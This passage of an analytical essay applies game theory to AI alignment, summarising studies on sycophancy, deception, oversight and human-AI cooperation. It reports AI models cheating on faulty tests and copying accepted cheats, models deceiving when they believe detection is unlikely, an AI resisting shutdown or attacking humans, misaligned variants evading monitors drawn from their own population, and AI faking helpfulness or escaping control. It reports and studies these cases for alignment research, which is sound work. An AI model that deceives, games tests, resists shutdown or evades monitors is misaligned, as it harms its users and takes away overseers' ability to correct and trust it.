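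If the AI agrees in a share s of its answers, the value of θ that best fits the data is

θ = s × p_S + (1 − s) × (1 − p_H)

The AI assumes that agreement wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it agrees whenever it believes θ is above one half. Suppose agreement actually wins approval 70 percent of the time and honesty 90 percent. An AI that always agrees learns that θ is 0.7, infers that honesty would win approval only 30 percent of the time, and keeps agreeing. An AI that is always honest learns that θ is 0.1 and stays honest. Both are Berk-Nash equilibria. The first holds because the AI believes that switching to honesty would lower its chance of approval by 40 percentage points, although it would actually raise it by 20.

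More data can't correct an AI that always agrees, because its model correctly predicts 70 percent approval. Occasional honest answers don't correct it either. If one answer in ten is honest, θ falls only to 0.64. The model then predicts approval for 36 percent of honest answers, when the true figure is 90 percent. Only a lower θ would reduce this error, but the many approvals the AI gets for agreeing keep θ high. The AI stops favoring agreement only if more than a third of its answers are honest.

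| Approval for agreement | Approval for honesty | Long-run behaviour with the one-number model | With a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | Honest | Honest |
| 70% | 90% | Either, depending on where it starts | Honest |
| 20% | 40% | Switches back and forth | Honest |
| 70% | 40% | Agrees | Agrees |

In the third row, each behaviour does poorly when the AI tries it, which makes the other look better. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can last if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below 0.5, which they call the safe region. If the AI's model is correct, p_H only needs to be higher than p_S.

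The one-number model is exactly right when p_S and p_H add up to 1, so the distance between their sum and 1 measures its error. The AI is safe, with honesty as the only lasting behaviour, when honesty's lead in approval, p_H − p_S, is larger than this error. In the second row the lead is 0.2 and the error is 0.6, so the AI can get stuck. If stricter graders lowered both rates by 30 percentage points, the lead would stay the same but the error would fall to zero, and honesty would be the only lasting behaviour.

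Xu and colleagues present safety as a discrete phase rather than a matter of degree. That is true of which behaviours can last, but in this model a small error can trap the AI in agreeing with the user only if honesty wins barely more approval than agreement. The approval lost is never larger than the error, though a user who acts on a false answer may lose much more, because approval doesn't measure that loss.

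### Beliefs that evidence can't reach

A second model in *Epistemic Traps* concerns deception. An honest AI gets 10. A deceptive one gets 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches it, so deception has a higher expected value than honesty only if the chance of being caught is below 45 percent. The AI can consider only a limited range of values for that chance. If the range is 0 to 10 percent and the true figure is 100 percent, its belief rises to 10 percent and stays there. It still expects an average of 80 from deception, although it gets −100 every time.

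If every failure rate the AI can believe in for deception is above 45 percent, the AI is always honest. If the range includes rates both above and below 45 percent, honesty is an equilibrium but a fragile one, because an honest AI collects no evidence about how often deception fails and may come to believe that the risk is low. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend designing the range of possible beliefs so that none of them would justify the unsafe action.

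On the lava square, such a restriction could be small. An AI that couldn't believe the chance of oversight was below the 0.2 percent threshold would always ask there, which would eliminate play/trust. The restriction would do no harm on safe squares, where the AI would still never ask.

Xu and colleagues tested both models on six language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. The language models were not trained for the experiment and learned only from a record of their last 10 choices and results in the prompt. In the sycophancy experiment, each one answered 50 queries containing factual errors under each of 100 combinations of p_S and p_H, with 10 repetitions. The median rate of sycophancy was close to zero for all six in the safe region, and close to 100% when agreement had high approval and honesty had low approval. Results varied widely between runs when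 both had high approval, and the language models switched most often when both had low approval.

The pattern matches the theory, but a much simpler rule would produce something similar. A model could repeat any choice that is approved and switch after any that isn't. It would then switch at 69 percent of steps with the approval rates in the table's third row, and at 15 percent with those in the second. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that these models represent honesty and agreement as opposites.

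In the deception experiment, Xu and colleagues used system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, to set its beliefs about the risk of detection. They ran 50 steps at each of 11 true detection rates, again with 10 repetitions. Models made overconfident by the prompt deceived nearly every time, even as detection approached certainty, while those made pessimistic almost never deceived, even when the risk was zero. Models given a range of 10 to 60 percent deceived less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop once it passed 45 percent. A stated belief can therefore outweigh 10 recent observations in the same prompt. The experiment did not test whether ordinary training gives a model beliefs this rigid.

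## Does cooperation survive when human and AI goals differ?

An AI that wants to help a person has a reason to correct its mistakes about what she wants, but one with goals of its own may understand her perfectly and still have no reason to help. Whether they cooperate then depends on how each can help or harm the other.

### From conflict to trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models humanity and a capable AI with conflicting goals as two players, each of which can try to disempower the other permanently or leave it alone. Under today's law, an AI is its developer's property. If the AI's goals overlap with the developer's by 40 percent, a replacement with an 80 percent overlap would be worth much more to the developer, who therefore has a reason to switch off or reprogram the original. This gives the AI a reason to resist, which gives humans a further reason to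 attack.

The result is a prisoner's dilemma. The table uses illustrative payoffs, with the human's first. To defect here means to attack.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Human cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Human defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates, and 1 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. This equilibrium survives any payoff error below 0.5, and it survives doubts about the other player because defecting is best whatever the other does. No equilibrium refinement can select mutual cooperation, so the players need a different game to cooperate.

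Salib and Goldstein consider several legal changes. Threatening the AI with penalties adds little, because it already expects humans to shut it down. Giving it a right not to be shut down fails too, because humans cannot credibly promise to respect that right as AI becomes more capable. The right is also roughly zero-sum, so whether it brings peace depends heavily on payoffs that nobody knows.

They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as computing power for a cancer cure. Each exchange leaves both sides better off, and both would lose all future exchanges if they went to war. An AI with property also has something to lose, so penalties can begin to deter it.

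### How patient and how sure?

The prospect of future trade prevents defection only if the players care enough about future payoffs. Suppose the table now describes one round of trade, in which defecting means cheating, and both players use an unforgiving strategy of cooperating until someone defects, then defecting forever. With a discount factor of γ, permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting gives 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is worth at least as much as defecting, and is therefore an equilibrium, when γ is 0.5 or more.

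When γ is exactly 0.5, however, cooperating makes sense only if a player is certain that the other is using the unforgiving strategy. If the other player might defect in every round, opening with cooperation risks a loss of 1 and is worthwhile only if the probability of meeting the unforgiving strategy is at least (1 − γ)/(3γ − 1). That threshold is 100 percent when γ is 0.5, 50 percent at 0.6 and about 6 percent at 0.9, so cooperation is risk dominant against permanent defection only when γ is at least 0.6.

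Mistakes can also end cooperation under the unforgiving strategy. If there is a 1 percent chance in each round that someone defects by accident, cooperation ends within 100 rounds about 63 percent of the time. If each side independently has a 1 percent chance of slipping, the figure is 87 percent. Both players then get 1 per round forever.

Under a forgiving strategy, both players respond to any defection by defecting for a fixed number of rounds, then return to cooperating. One round of punishment is not enough with these payoffs, because a player who cheats gains 2 now and loses only 2 later. The table shows longer punishments. Its last column assumes one accidental defection per 100 cooperative rounds and ignores mistakes during punishment.

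| Rounds of punishment | Equilibrium from a γ of | Risk dominant from a γ of | Confidence needed as γ nears 1 | Long-run average payoff with slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 33% | 2.96 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 11% | 2.90 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 5% | 2.81 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.60 | Almost none | 1.00 |

Forgiveness recovers nearly all the value that accidents would otherwise destroy, but a permanent defector can exploit a forgiving player again after every punishment. With two-round punishments, even an extremely patient player must see at least a one-in-three chance that the other side is also willing to cooperate. Ten-round punishments are a good compromise here, since they require little more patience than the unforgiving strategy and still yield an average of 2.81.

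Forgiveness can repair a missed delivery but not a successful attack, because no partner is left to forgive it. Cooperation also depends on what the attacker could earn alone. If an AI could break off relations and then get w per round instead of 1, it would cooperate only if its patience, γ, were at least 2/(5 − w). This threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67 when w is 2, and to 0.95 when w is 2.9. If w is 3 or more, the AI would not cooperate however patient it was.

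### Too many equilibria to refine

Even when cooperation is an equilibrium, it is one of many. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than they could guarantee alone, which is 1 in the example. The human might cooperate in every round while the AI defects in three rounds out of five. She would average 1.2 and the AI 4.2, and she would accept this because her alternative is 1.

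Refinements cannot reliably shorten this list. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2012) extend their earlier result about small errors in beliefs to repeated games. For any payoffs the folk theorem allows, apart from borderline cases, if the players are patient enough, some model with almost the same beliefs has only one rational outcome. The players expect that outcome to give them approximately those payoffs. In one such model, they expect payoffs close to the 1.2 and 4.2 split.

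They show how this works with a two-round prisoner's dilemma. If the payoffs are common knowledge, both players defect in both rounds in every equilibrium. Now suppose the AI is almost sure of these payoffs and expects the human always to defect. It gives a tiny probability to a different game, where cooperating is always best and the human always cooperates. The AI defects in the first round. If the human cooperates in that round, the AI concludes that they are playing the different game and cooperates in the second.

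A human who expects to meet this AI should cooperate in the first round. She gets 0 in that round and 5 by exploiting the AI in the second, while defecting twice would give her only 2. If she has the same slight doubt about the game, an unexpected cooperative move from the AI would make her cooperate in the second round too. Her only rational plan is then tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

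Weinstein and Yildiz prove that their folk theorem still holds if everyone knows that the game repeats, knows the discount factor, and is unsure only about the payoffs in a single round. Designers therefore cannot escape the result just by making the length and structure of the relationship clear.

### Cooperation that passes the tests

Cooperation does better under a different standard of robustness. Weinstein and Yildiz contrast their theorem with work by Sylvain Chassang and Satoru Takahashi, who follow Kajii and Morris in requiring that different payoffs be unlikely before the players learn anything. Chassang and Takahashi also assume that each player's private information is independent from round to round. Under these assumptions, an equilibrium is robust if it is risk dominant in each round once later payoffs are included. For the strategies in the table above, this condition gives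 the figures in the risk-dominance column, so the unforgiving strategy passes at 0.6 or above. The independence assumption suits temporary glitches better than a persistent fault in an AI.

People and AI agents may also meet only once and rely on reputation. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, study a large population whose members meet a new partner each time and see a few of that partner's past actions. Including a small fraction of players who follow fixed strategies regardless of their interests eliminates several cooperative equilibria that earlier papers proposed.

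In the one pattern that survives, players cooperate with a partner whose sample shows no defections, sometimes defect if it shows one, and defect if it shows two or more. This equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect and evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group who switched strategy together would do worse. Most versions are also strictly perfect.

The pattern fails with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 if players see only their partner's past actions. Defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so players have less reason to defect against someone with a bad record. A habitual defector can then do better than a cooperator, and always defecting is the only perfect equilibrium. If the payoff for being exploited were −2 instead of 0, defecting would gain 3 against a defector, and cooperation could survive.

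Heller and Mohlin prove that cooperation can also survive in every prisoner's dilemma if the record shows only how a player treated partners who cooperated. Players can then retaliate against defectors without damaging their own reputations. Showing what both sides did in past encounters is not enough here, because a defector's gain of 2 is more than half the 3 that a cooperating partner loses. A reputation system for AI agents could record only how each agent treated cooperators, though universal defection would still be a perfect equilibrium.

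### When the AI no longer needs humans

Trade and reputation both depend on the other side having something to offer. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, examines what happens as this condition fails. Humans and an AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources, and the paper compares how well off humans end up with how well off they were before AI. If AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, humans need one third of the stock to be as well off as before.

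An AI that does not care about humans shares resources only to keep their help. In this example, humans benefit from a deal only if they get more than a third of the stock. If the AI could produce 50 percent of its output without them, it would give up at most half the stock, so a deal is possible. If it could produce 80 percent alone, it would give up at most a fifth, which is too little. A deal can benefit both sides only if the AI could produce less than two thirds of its output alone. The AI's capability does not by itself affect whether a deal is possible, because it raises output with and without human help in the same proportion.

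Humans also have leverage if they can destroy part of the AI's output when bargaining fails. They can stay above their old standard only if the fraction of output that depends on them and the fraction they can destroy add up to more than a third. If the AI is fully independent, conflict would have to destroy more than a third of its output.

Human leverage over an AI makes a good deal possible but does not guarantee one. Suppose that if bargaining broke down, humans would be left with half of what they had before AI. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, humans get barely more than that half, even if the AI depends on them completely. Individual people may also have little power, because an AI that needs human labour can make people who offer the same labour compete with each other.

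Mohseni answers Salib and Goldstein that contract and property rights support peace while trade is worth more to the AI than defecting, but that the gains from trade disappear as the AI stops needing humans. If laws still bound the AI after that, someone would have to enforce them, and the outcome would depend on the enforcer's goals. Salib and Goldstein reply in part that humans may keep a comparative advantage for a long time, since AI labour could become too valuable to spend on lesser tasks. In Mohseni's model, that advantage protects humans only if their contribution is worth more than the share they need. Salib and Goldstein also exclude the most capable AIs from their argument, so Mohseni disagrees with them more about how long the gains from trade will last than about what happens once they are gone.

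Once the AI is independent and loses nothing from conflict, humans stay above their old standard only if it gives enough weight to the human payoff. Mohseni measures alignment as this weight, with the rest going to the AI's own goal. If humans need a third of the resources, the weight must be at least 0.35 when the AI's output per unit of resources is 1, 0.84 when it is 10, and 0.98 when it is 100.

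The required weight's rise towards 1 depends on the AI's goals being insatiable, so that extra resources become more valuable to it as its capability grows. Mohseni tested thousands of parameter combinations. Among those where the AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could do humans great harm, the median required weight was 0.984 with insatiable goals and 0.511 when the value of resources did not grow with capability. These figures depend on the units used for the two payoffs. An AI that can get everything it wants without taking anything from humans does not have to leave them worse off.

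### Can selection keep AI helpful?

Alignment also has to persist as AI variants compete. In Mohseni's model, variants that keep more resources spread faster. If aligned variants leave a third of their resources to humans, misaligned ones take over unless sanctions cost them at least a third of theirs on average. Monitors who catch 90 percent of misaligned variants and remove half their resources impose an average loss of 45 percent, which is enough to stop the takeover. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, they catch fewer misaligned variants as misalignment spreads. With these numbers, misaligned variants take over once they make up more than about 26 percent of the population.

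*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how selection can favour helpful AI. Copies of a model share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can disable them all. Helpfulness slows a model's growth in normal times, but if humans prefer to restore copies that have helped them, it protects the model's lineage after a failure.

Suppose failures occur in 2 percent of AI generations, and helping humans takes 10 percent of a copy's resources. Selection then favours helping at most 20 percent of the time (2 percent divided by 10 percent). Even this requires humans to direct their restoration correctly at least 86 percent of the time, and this selection for helping disappears once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can. Rewards in normal times are far more effective. If humans are right 95 percent of the time, a reward worth just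 over 11 percent of normal growth makes constant helpfulness the best strategy. That supports Salib and Goldstein's emphasis on trade, as long as humans can keep providing the reward.

Selection may still favour less help than humans need to survive. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, AI had to help at least 32 percent of the time for humans to keep growing as AI became more abundant. They ran one set of conditions 1,000 times, changing only when the failures occurred, and humans prevailed in 52 percent of runs. In one of these successful runs, five early failures slowed the AI population's growth while human capacity grew. In a different run with only one early failure, humans died out. AI that cannot restore itself at all cannot drive humans to extinction in this model, because human decline weakens it too.

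Humans can also penalise unhelpful AI directly, but the right penalty depends on how well they can recognise unhelpfulness. In Lo and Zhao's example, helping reduces an AI's growth by 10 percent, faking helpfulness by 15 percent and escaping control by 20 percent. If evaluators are wrong 10 percent of the time, genuine helpfulness outcompetes the alternatives only when the penalty cuts an unhelpful AI's growth by 12 to 56 percent. A heavier penalty favours faking, because evaluators sometimes punish helpful AIs by mistake. By the same formulas, an error rate of 20 percent narrows the range to 16 to 28 percent, and above an error rate of about 27 percent no penalty works.

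### Can competing AIs make up for each other's faults?

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a person can sometimes do well even if none of the AIs she consults shares her goals. For example, a doctor wants the best treatment for her patients. Several drug companies offer AI advisers, and each adviser also favours its own company's drug. If every treatment uses one of these drugs, the biases cancel out, and the average of the advisers' goals matches the doctor's goals exactly.

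More generally, suppose some weighted average of the AIs' goals, adjusted by a constant, is always within ε of the user's own. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium among the providers, she gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI could give her. Because this holds in every equilibrium, there is no counterpart to the lava game's play/trust.

The proof considers what would happen if each provider in turn switched to the most helpful adviser possible. The theorem assumes the doctor would respond the same way whichever provider switched, as she would if the adviser could always show her the best treatment. In equilibrium, no provider would gain from switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs would not rise. That average tracks the doctor's payoff to within ε, so hers could rise by at most 2ε.

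The guarantee weakens gradually if a competitor is missing. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, there are three drugs, and each adviser gets a bonus of 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its drug. With all three companies present, ε is zero. If one leaves, the best available average has an ε of 0.05, so the doctor could lose up to 0.1. She could lose more if the advisers share a bias. If every adviser gets 0.2 when the doctor prescribes any drug instead of none, ε is 0.1 and she could lose up to 0.2, however many companies compete.

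In one experiment, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, using one prompt to represent a person and up to 100 rewordings of it to represent imperfect AIs. The best weighted average came much closer to the person's judgements than any single AI did. The main theorem also assumes that the user knows how each AI behaves and that she responds optimally. A further result doesn't need the assumption about her response to a switch, provided that she evaluates all the AIs and then uses only the best one.

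The models measure alignment differently, so their answers to how much is enough are not on one scale.

| | What counts as alignment | How much is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Salib and Goldstein | Shared goals | Possibly very little, while trade is worth more than conflict |
| Mohseni | Weight on the human payoff | Possibly none while humans have leverage, then close to 1 if the AI's goals are insatiable |
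| Lo and Zhao | Share of actions that help humans | More than a required share, 32% in their simulations |
| Collina and colleagues | Closeness of a weighted average of AI goals to the user's | Within ε, for a loss of at most 2ε |

The most important difference is who controls the outcome. In Collina and colleagues' model, the user makes the final decision, and the AIs can influence it only through what they tell her. In Mohseni's model, the AI controls resources directly. Competition among several AIs can raise the human share there, but only up to the value of what humans contribute, which falls to zero as the AIs become independent of humans. Copies of one model might also bargain as a single party instead of competing. The doctor's protection depends on her remaining the one who prescribes.

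## Do trained systems settle on the robust equilibria?

If a trained system reaches an equilibrium, it does so by repeatedly adjusting its behaviour to the rewards it receives. The equilibrium it reaches depends on where training starts, how much it explores, and how the learning rule treats a partner's mistakes.

### How noise selects an equilibrium

Exploration during training works like trembles. Game theorists study its effect with rules such as log-linear learning, in which one player at a time reconsiders its action. That player usually picks the better reply to what the other is doing, but sometimes picks the worse one. Mistakes that reduce the player's payoff more are rarer, and a lower temperature makes all mistakes rarer.

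Garrido-Merchán applies this rule to a stag hunt. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who hunts hares gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 1. At a temperature of 2, both hunt the stag 26 percent of the time and both hunt hares 43 percent of the time. At 0.5, the figures are 12 and 85 percent, and at 0.1 both hunt hares more than 99.99 percent of the time. Hunting hares is risk dominant, although both hunters would prefer the stag. This result comes from the game and the noise, so more data or a larger network would not change it.

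The same problem arises in the version of the email game where a player who takes a precaution alone loses 3. At a temperature of 0.5, log-linear learners would spend 88 percent of their time at play/trust and 12 percent at ask/oversee, even though ask/oversee gives both of them a higher payoff. In potential games, log-linear learning favours the outcome with the highest potential, which is also the robust outcome by Ui's theorem.

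Beside the lava, that outcome is ask/oversee, so noise helps. Even at a temperature of 10, the players would spend 98 percent of their time there. But they could take a long time to arrive. If they start at play/trust, one of them must first take a precaution by mistake, at a loss of 0.1, and the other must then reconsider before the first changes back. This takes about 300 revisions on average at a temperature of 0.02, 44,000 at 0.01 and a billion at 0.005. Even a correct result about what happens as noise vanishes may therefore be of little use for predicting the outcome of a training run of ordinary length.

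Other learning rules select other equilibria. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) simulates a similar stag hunt. Standard noisy learners mostly played the risk-dominant outcome, but when the rule also compared each payoff with what the learner had come to expect, they mostly played the better-paying one. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) proves that a rule based on testing beliefs about the other players can select the approximate equilibria that are best for the worst-off player. That criterion favours the stag in Garrido-Merchán's game.

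Choosing the outcome with the higher payoff can make a system more fragile. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), two agents learned a stag hunt with payoffs of 4 for a shared stag, 2 for a hare and 0 for hunting the stag alone. The less risk-averse agents learned to hunt the stag and got a combined return of about 60, while the most risk-averse learned to hunt hares and got about 20. Adding noise to the partner's behaviour sharply reduced the stag hunters' returns, while the hare hunters kept most of theirs. Neither outcome is risk dominant with these payoffs, since each choice is better when the partner is more than 50 percent likely to make it too, so the agents' attitude to risk determined which outcome they learned.

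### Training an AI and its overseer together

Overman and Bayati trained both players in their gridworld at the same time, each adjusting only its own strategy. They made the human's part deliberately weak. When the AI asked and the human oversaw, the system took a random action that avoided the lava, chosen without information about the goal's location. Violations fell from about 15 percent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. The share of steps at which each player took its precaution fell from about 50 to 28 percent.

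Starting near 50 percent made success much easier because it put both players far above the 0.2 percent threshold for ask/oversee on a single lava square. The experiment doesn't show that training would move a pair out of play/trust once they had settled there.

A further gridworld test penalized only the AI for asking, by 0.05, and only the human for overseeing, by 0.5. Violations again reached zero, with the AI asking at about 40 percent of steps and the human overseeing at about 32 percent. On the single square, the thresholds would be 0.1 percent for the AI and 1 percent for the human, so ask/oversee would still be robust by a wide margin. The theoretical guarantee is far weaker than this result, because with private penalties of up to 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound for imperfectly shared rewards allows the human to lose as much as 200, four times the penalty for walking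 into the lava.

The main experiment used 144 simulated tasks in which an assistant operates software tools and the user's instructions leave something out. In one, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 p.m. but doesn't say when access should end. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned separately, played the AI and the human. They trained on 114 of the tasks and were tested on the other 30. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 3 at every step, so the models had to learn when precautions were worthwhile.

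For the smart-lock task, Overman and Bayati calculate an expected reward of −32 if the players always play and trust, about −18 if they always ask and oversee, and about +21 if they take precautions only at the two risky steps. The +21 seems too high because it counts only one penalty of 3 per risky step and leaves out the 30 percent chance that oversight halts the task. The method used for the −18 gives about +10.5, which is still well above the other two. Over ten training runs, the average reward on the test tasks rose from about −20 to +8.4.

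| | Early in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AI asks at risky steps | About 85% | 99.4% |
| Overseer model oversees at risky steps | About 85% | 99.8% |
| AI asks at safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Overseer model oversees at safe steps | 40–50% | 2.7% |
| Risky steps without both precautions, if lapses are independent | About 28% | About 0.8% |

The last row is calculated from the others because the published results for these tasks include rates of asking and overseeing but not violation rates. Unprotected steps caused harm 70 to 95 percent of the time, so the trained pair would cause harm at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 percent of risky steps. One run had a high rate of asking at risky steps partly because it asked too much overall, including at 19 percent of safe steps.

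These models also started with prompts that favored precautions, telling the AI to ask when a task was ambiguous or risky and the overseer to step in under similar conditions. Exploration alone would probably not have been enough to move a pair away from playing and trusting. At the first risky step in the smart-lock task, the expected harm is 32, so a precaution with a penalty of 3 is worthwhile only if the other player takes theirs more than about 9 percent of the time. The models chose at random in 10 percent of cases during training. In a pair that otherwise played and trusted, this would produce each precaution only about 5 percent of the time, so neither player would have had an incentive to change.

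### Teams with a shared strategy

Many AI systems run as copies of one model, and developers often train the copies as a team with a shared strategy. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) studied common-payoff games in which interchangeable players use the same strategy. Training typically finds a local optimum, where no small change to the shared strategy raises the payoff. The researchers proved that every such optimum is a Nash equilibrium, so no player could gain by changing its own strategy alone, however large the change.

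The proof is by contradiction. It assumes that a shared strategy is a local optimum but that one player could gain by switching to some action. If every interchangeable player shifts a tiny probability ε to that action, the chance that exactly one of them switches is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more switch is roughly proportional to ε². For a small enough ε, the gain from single switches outweighs any harm from multiple ones. This small change would therefore improve the shared strategy, which contradicts the assumption that it was a local optimum.

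The result holds approximately if the payoffs are slightly unequal or training stops slightly short of the optimum. An error of ε gives an approximate equilibrium in which no player can gain more than kε by changing only their own strategy, where k depends on the game.

The theorem also covers players with different roles, such as an AI and its overseer, but it doesn't distinguish good equilibria from bad ones. Play/trust beside the lava is a local optimum because, if both players take precautions with the same small probability, the shared payoff falls unless that probability is above 0.4 percent. A training method that makes only small improvements can stop at play/trust, and by the theorem neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone.

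Emmons and colleagues also ask what happens when several players deviate together. In one example, two self-driving taxis each choose between a group of people going home and a group going to work. The shared payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If both must use the same strategy, the best they can do is each toss a coin, which gives an average payoff of 1.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, but if one taxi starts choosing work 60 percent of the time, the other does better by always choosing home, and the pair drifts away from the coin toss. Two copies of a monitoring model that must each pick one of two logs to inspect would face the same problem.

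Except in certain degenerate cases, a shared local optimum withstands small joint deviations only if nobody randomises. In random games with two to five players and two to five actions, the best shared strategy involved randomising in 36 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the game's size. In games that reward everyone for choosing the same action, the best shared strategy never involved randomising. The instability is not always harmful, as the taxis drift towards a better outcome, but it can surprise a designer who tested only one deviation at a time.

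### When one agent's cheat is accepted

Agents can also change their behaviour after training ends. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. The 17 experiments involved six frontier models and about 20,000 agents.

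When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, and an automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Some of this gap may arise because a problem that tempted one agent probably tempted others. A later experiment avoided this confound by planting the cheats. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent in the model used for most of the experiments, and from 9 to 86 percent in another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

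Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw them cheated too. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. With a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when the record showed it as accepted.

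Most equilibrium tests consider one deviation at a time, and Selten's trembles are independent, but cheating clustered in Vaid's networks of 256 agents. There, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. An error rate measured on isolated agents would therefore badly underestimate how often several fail together. The cheating did not spread to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents in the same networks followed the rule.

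The study does not show whether honest work is an equilibrium between AI agents and an overseer. The automatic check applied a fixed rule, had no payoff, and could not inspect more closely when cheating rose, as a strategic overseer might. The agents' payoffs are unknown, and their weights never changed, so they were not learning from rewards. They may have taken an accepted cheat as a demonstration of how to pass, or as evidence that the rule didn't really apply. If the second explanation is right, the agents were mistaken about which game they were playing. That explanation fits the finding that telling agents who worked alone how acceptance worked was enough to produce cheating.

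### Real people as partners

In Overman and Bayati's tool-use experiment, the overseer was a model that had trained alongside the AI. Agents that train together can develop conventions that outsiders don't share. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found such conventions in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. When holding an onion below a cooking pot, some of the separately trained agents tended to move left, while others tended to move up towards the pot.

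Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with many such partners across many kitchens, then had 73 people play with it and with five agents trained with earlier methods. The new agent earned the highest average score, although it had never trained on the kitchens used in the test. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. These results support training an AI with varied overseers, though all the partners had the same goal of delivering soup and none had to decide whether to stop a dangerous action.

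People may also adapt less to an AI than to each other. In another Overcooked study, reported in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from round to round as they worked out a shared strategy, while human-AI pairs' performance stayed flat.

People can rely on an AI too little or too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes a quiz tournament with 23 people and 16 AI agents, in which people delegated to the AI less often than they should have. Software developers seem to rely on AI too much. Claude Code, a programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

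Most of those commands are probably safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers stopped it. The rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which may have made them less careful, but low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions. Anthropic also used these results to argue for replacing most requests with an automatic check.

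The next table applies these rates to the lava square, where the AI always asks and the human only sometimes stops the harm.

| How often the human steps in | Average payoff | Largest bonus for playing at which the AI still asks |
|---|---|---|
| Always | −0.2 | 49.9 |
| 17% | −41.6 | 8.4 |
| 13.6% | −43.3 | 6.7 |
| 5% | −47.6 | 2.4 |

A correctly trained AI would keep asking in every row, so its behaviour would look the same while the protection largely disappeared. The room for error in its reward would also shrink, from 49.9 to 2.4.

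The overseer's inattention may be a reasonable response to too many requests. If an AI asks on every square and only one square in 1,000 has lava, overseeing prevents an average loss of 0.05 but carries a penalty of 0.1, so the human prefers to trust. She prefers to oversee only if more than one request in 500 is dangerous. Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3 percent of requests to run a command, so they do respond to the kind of request. An AI that asks selectively may therefore get better oversight than one that always defers.

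### Does corrigibility correct itself?

If a system ends up slightly wrong after training, later corrections might repair the error or make it worse. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the optimistic case in a 2017 essay, *Corrigibility*. He defines the term broadly, as an AI's tendency to help people find and fix its mistakes, stay informed and remain in control.

Christiano argues that an AI with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences can still tell that she would want that idea to become more accurate. It would therefore help her correct it, and would build successors that share her preferences instead of its own distorted version of them. Designers would only need to get close enough at the start, because a range of imperfect starting points, which he calls a broad basin of attraction, would lead to the same good result.

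Christiano's claim depends on why the AI defers. He writes that if it accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, a slight difference in values could make them adversaries. He makes the same criticism of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning when the AI's model of the human is wrong, as it was in Carey's sign-error game. His claim is about an AI that acts on what the overseer wants now, including her wish to be able to switch it off. He also accepts that some small changes would push an AI out of the basin, and that an AI that has learned to be corrigible may fail in unfamiliar situations.

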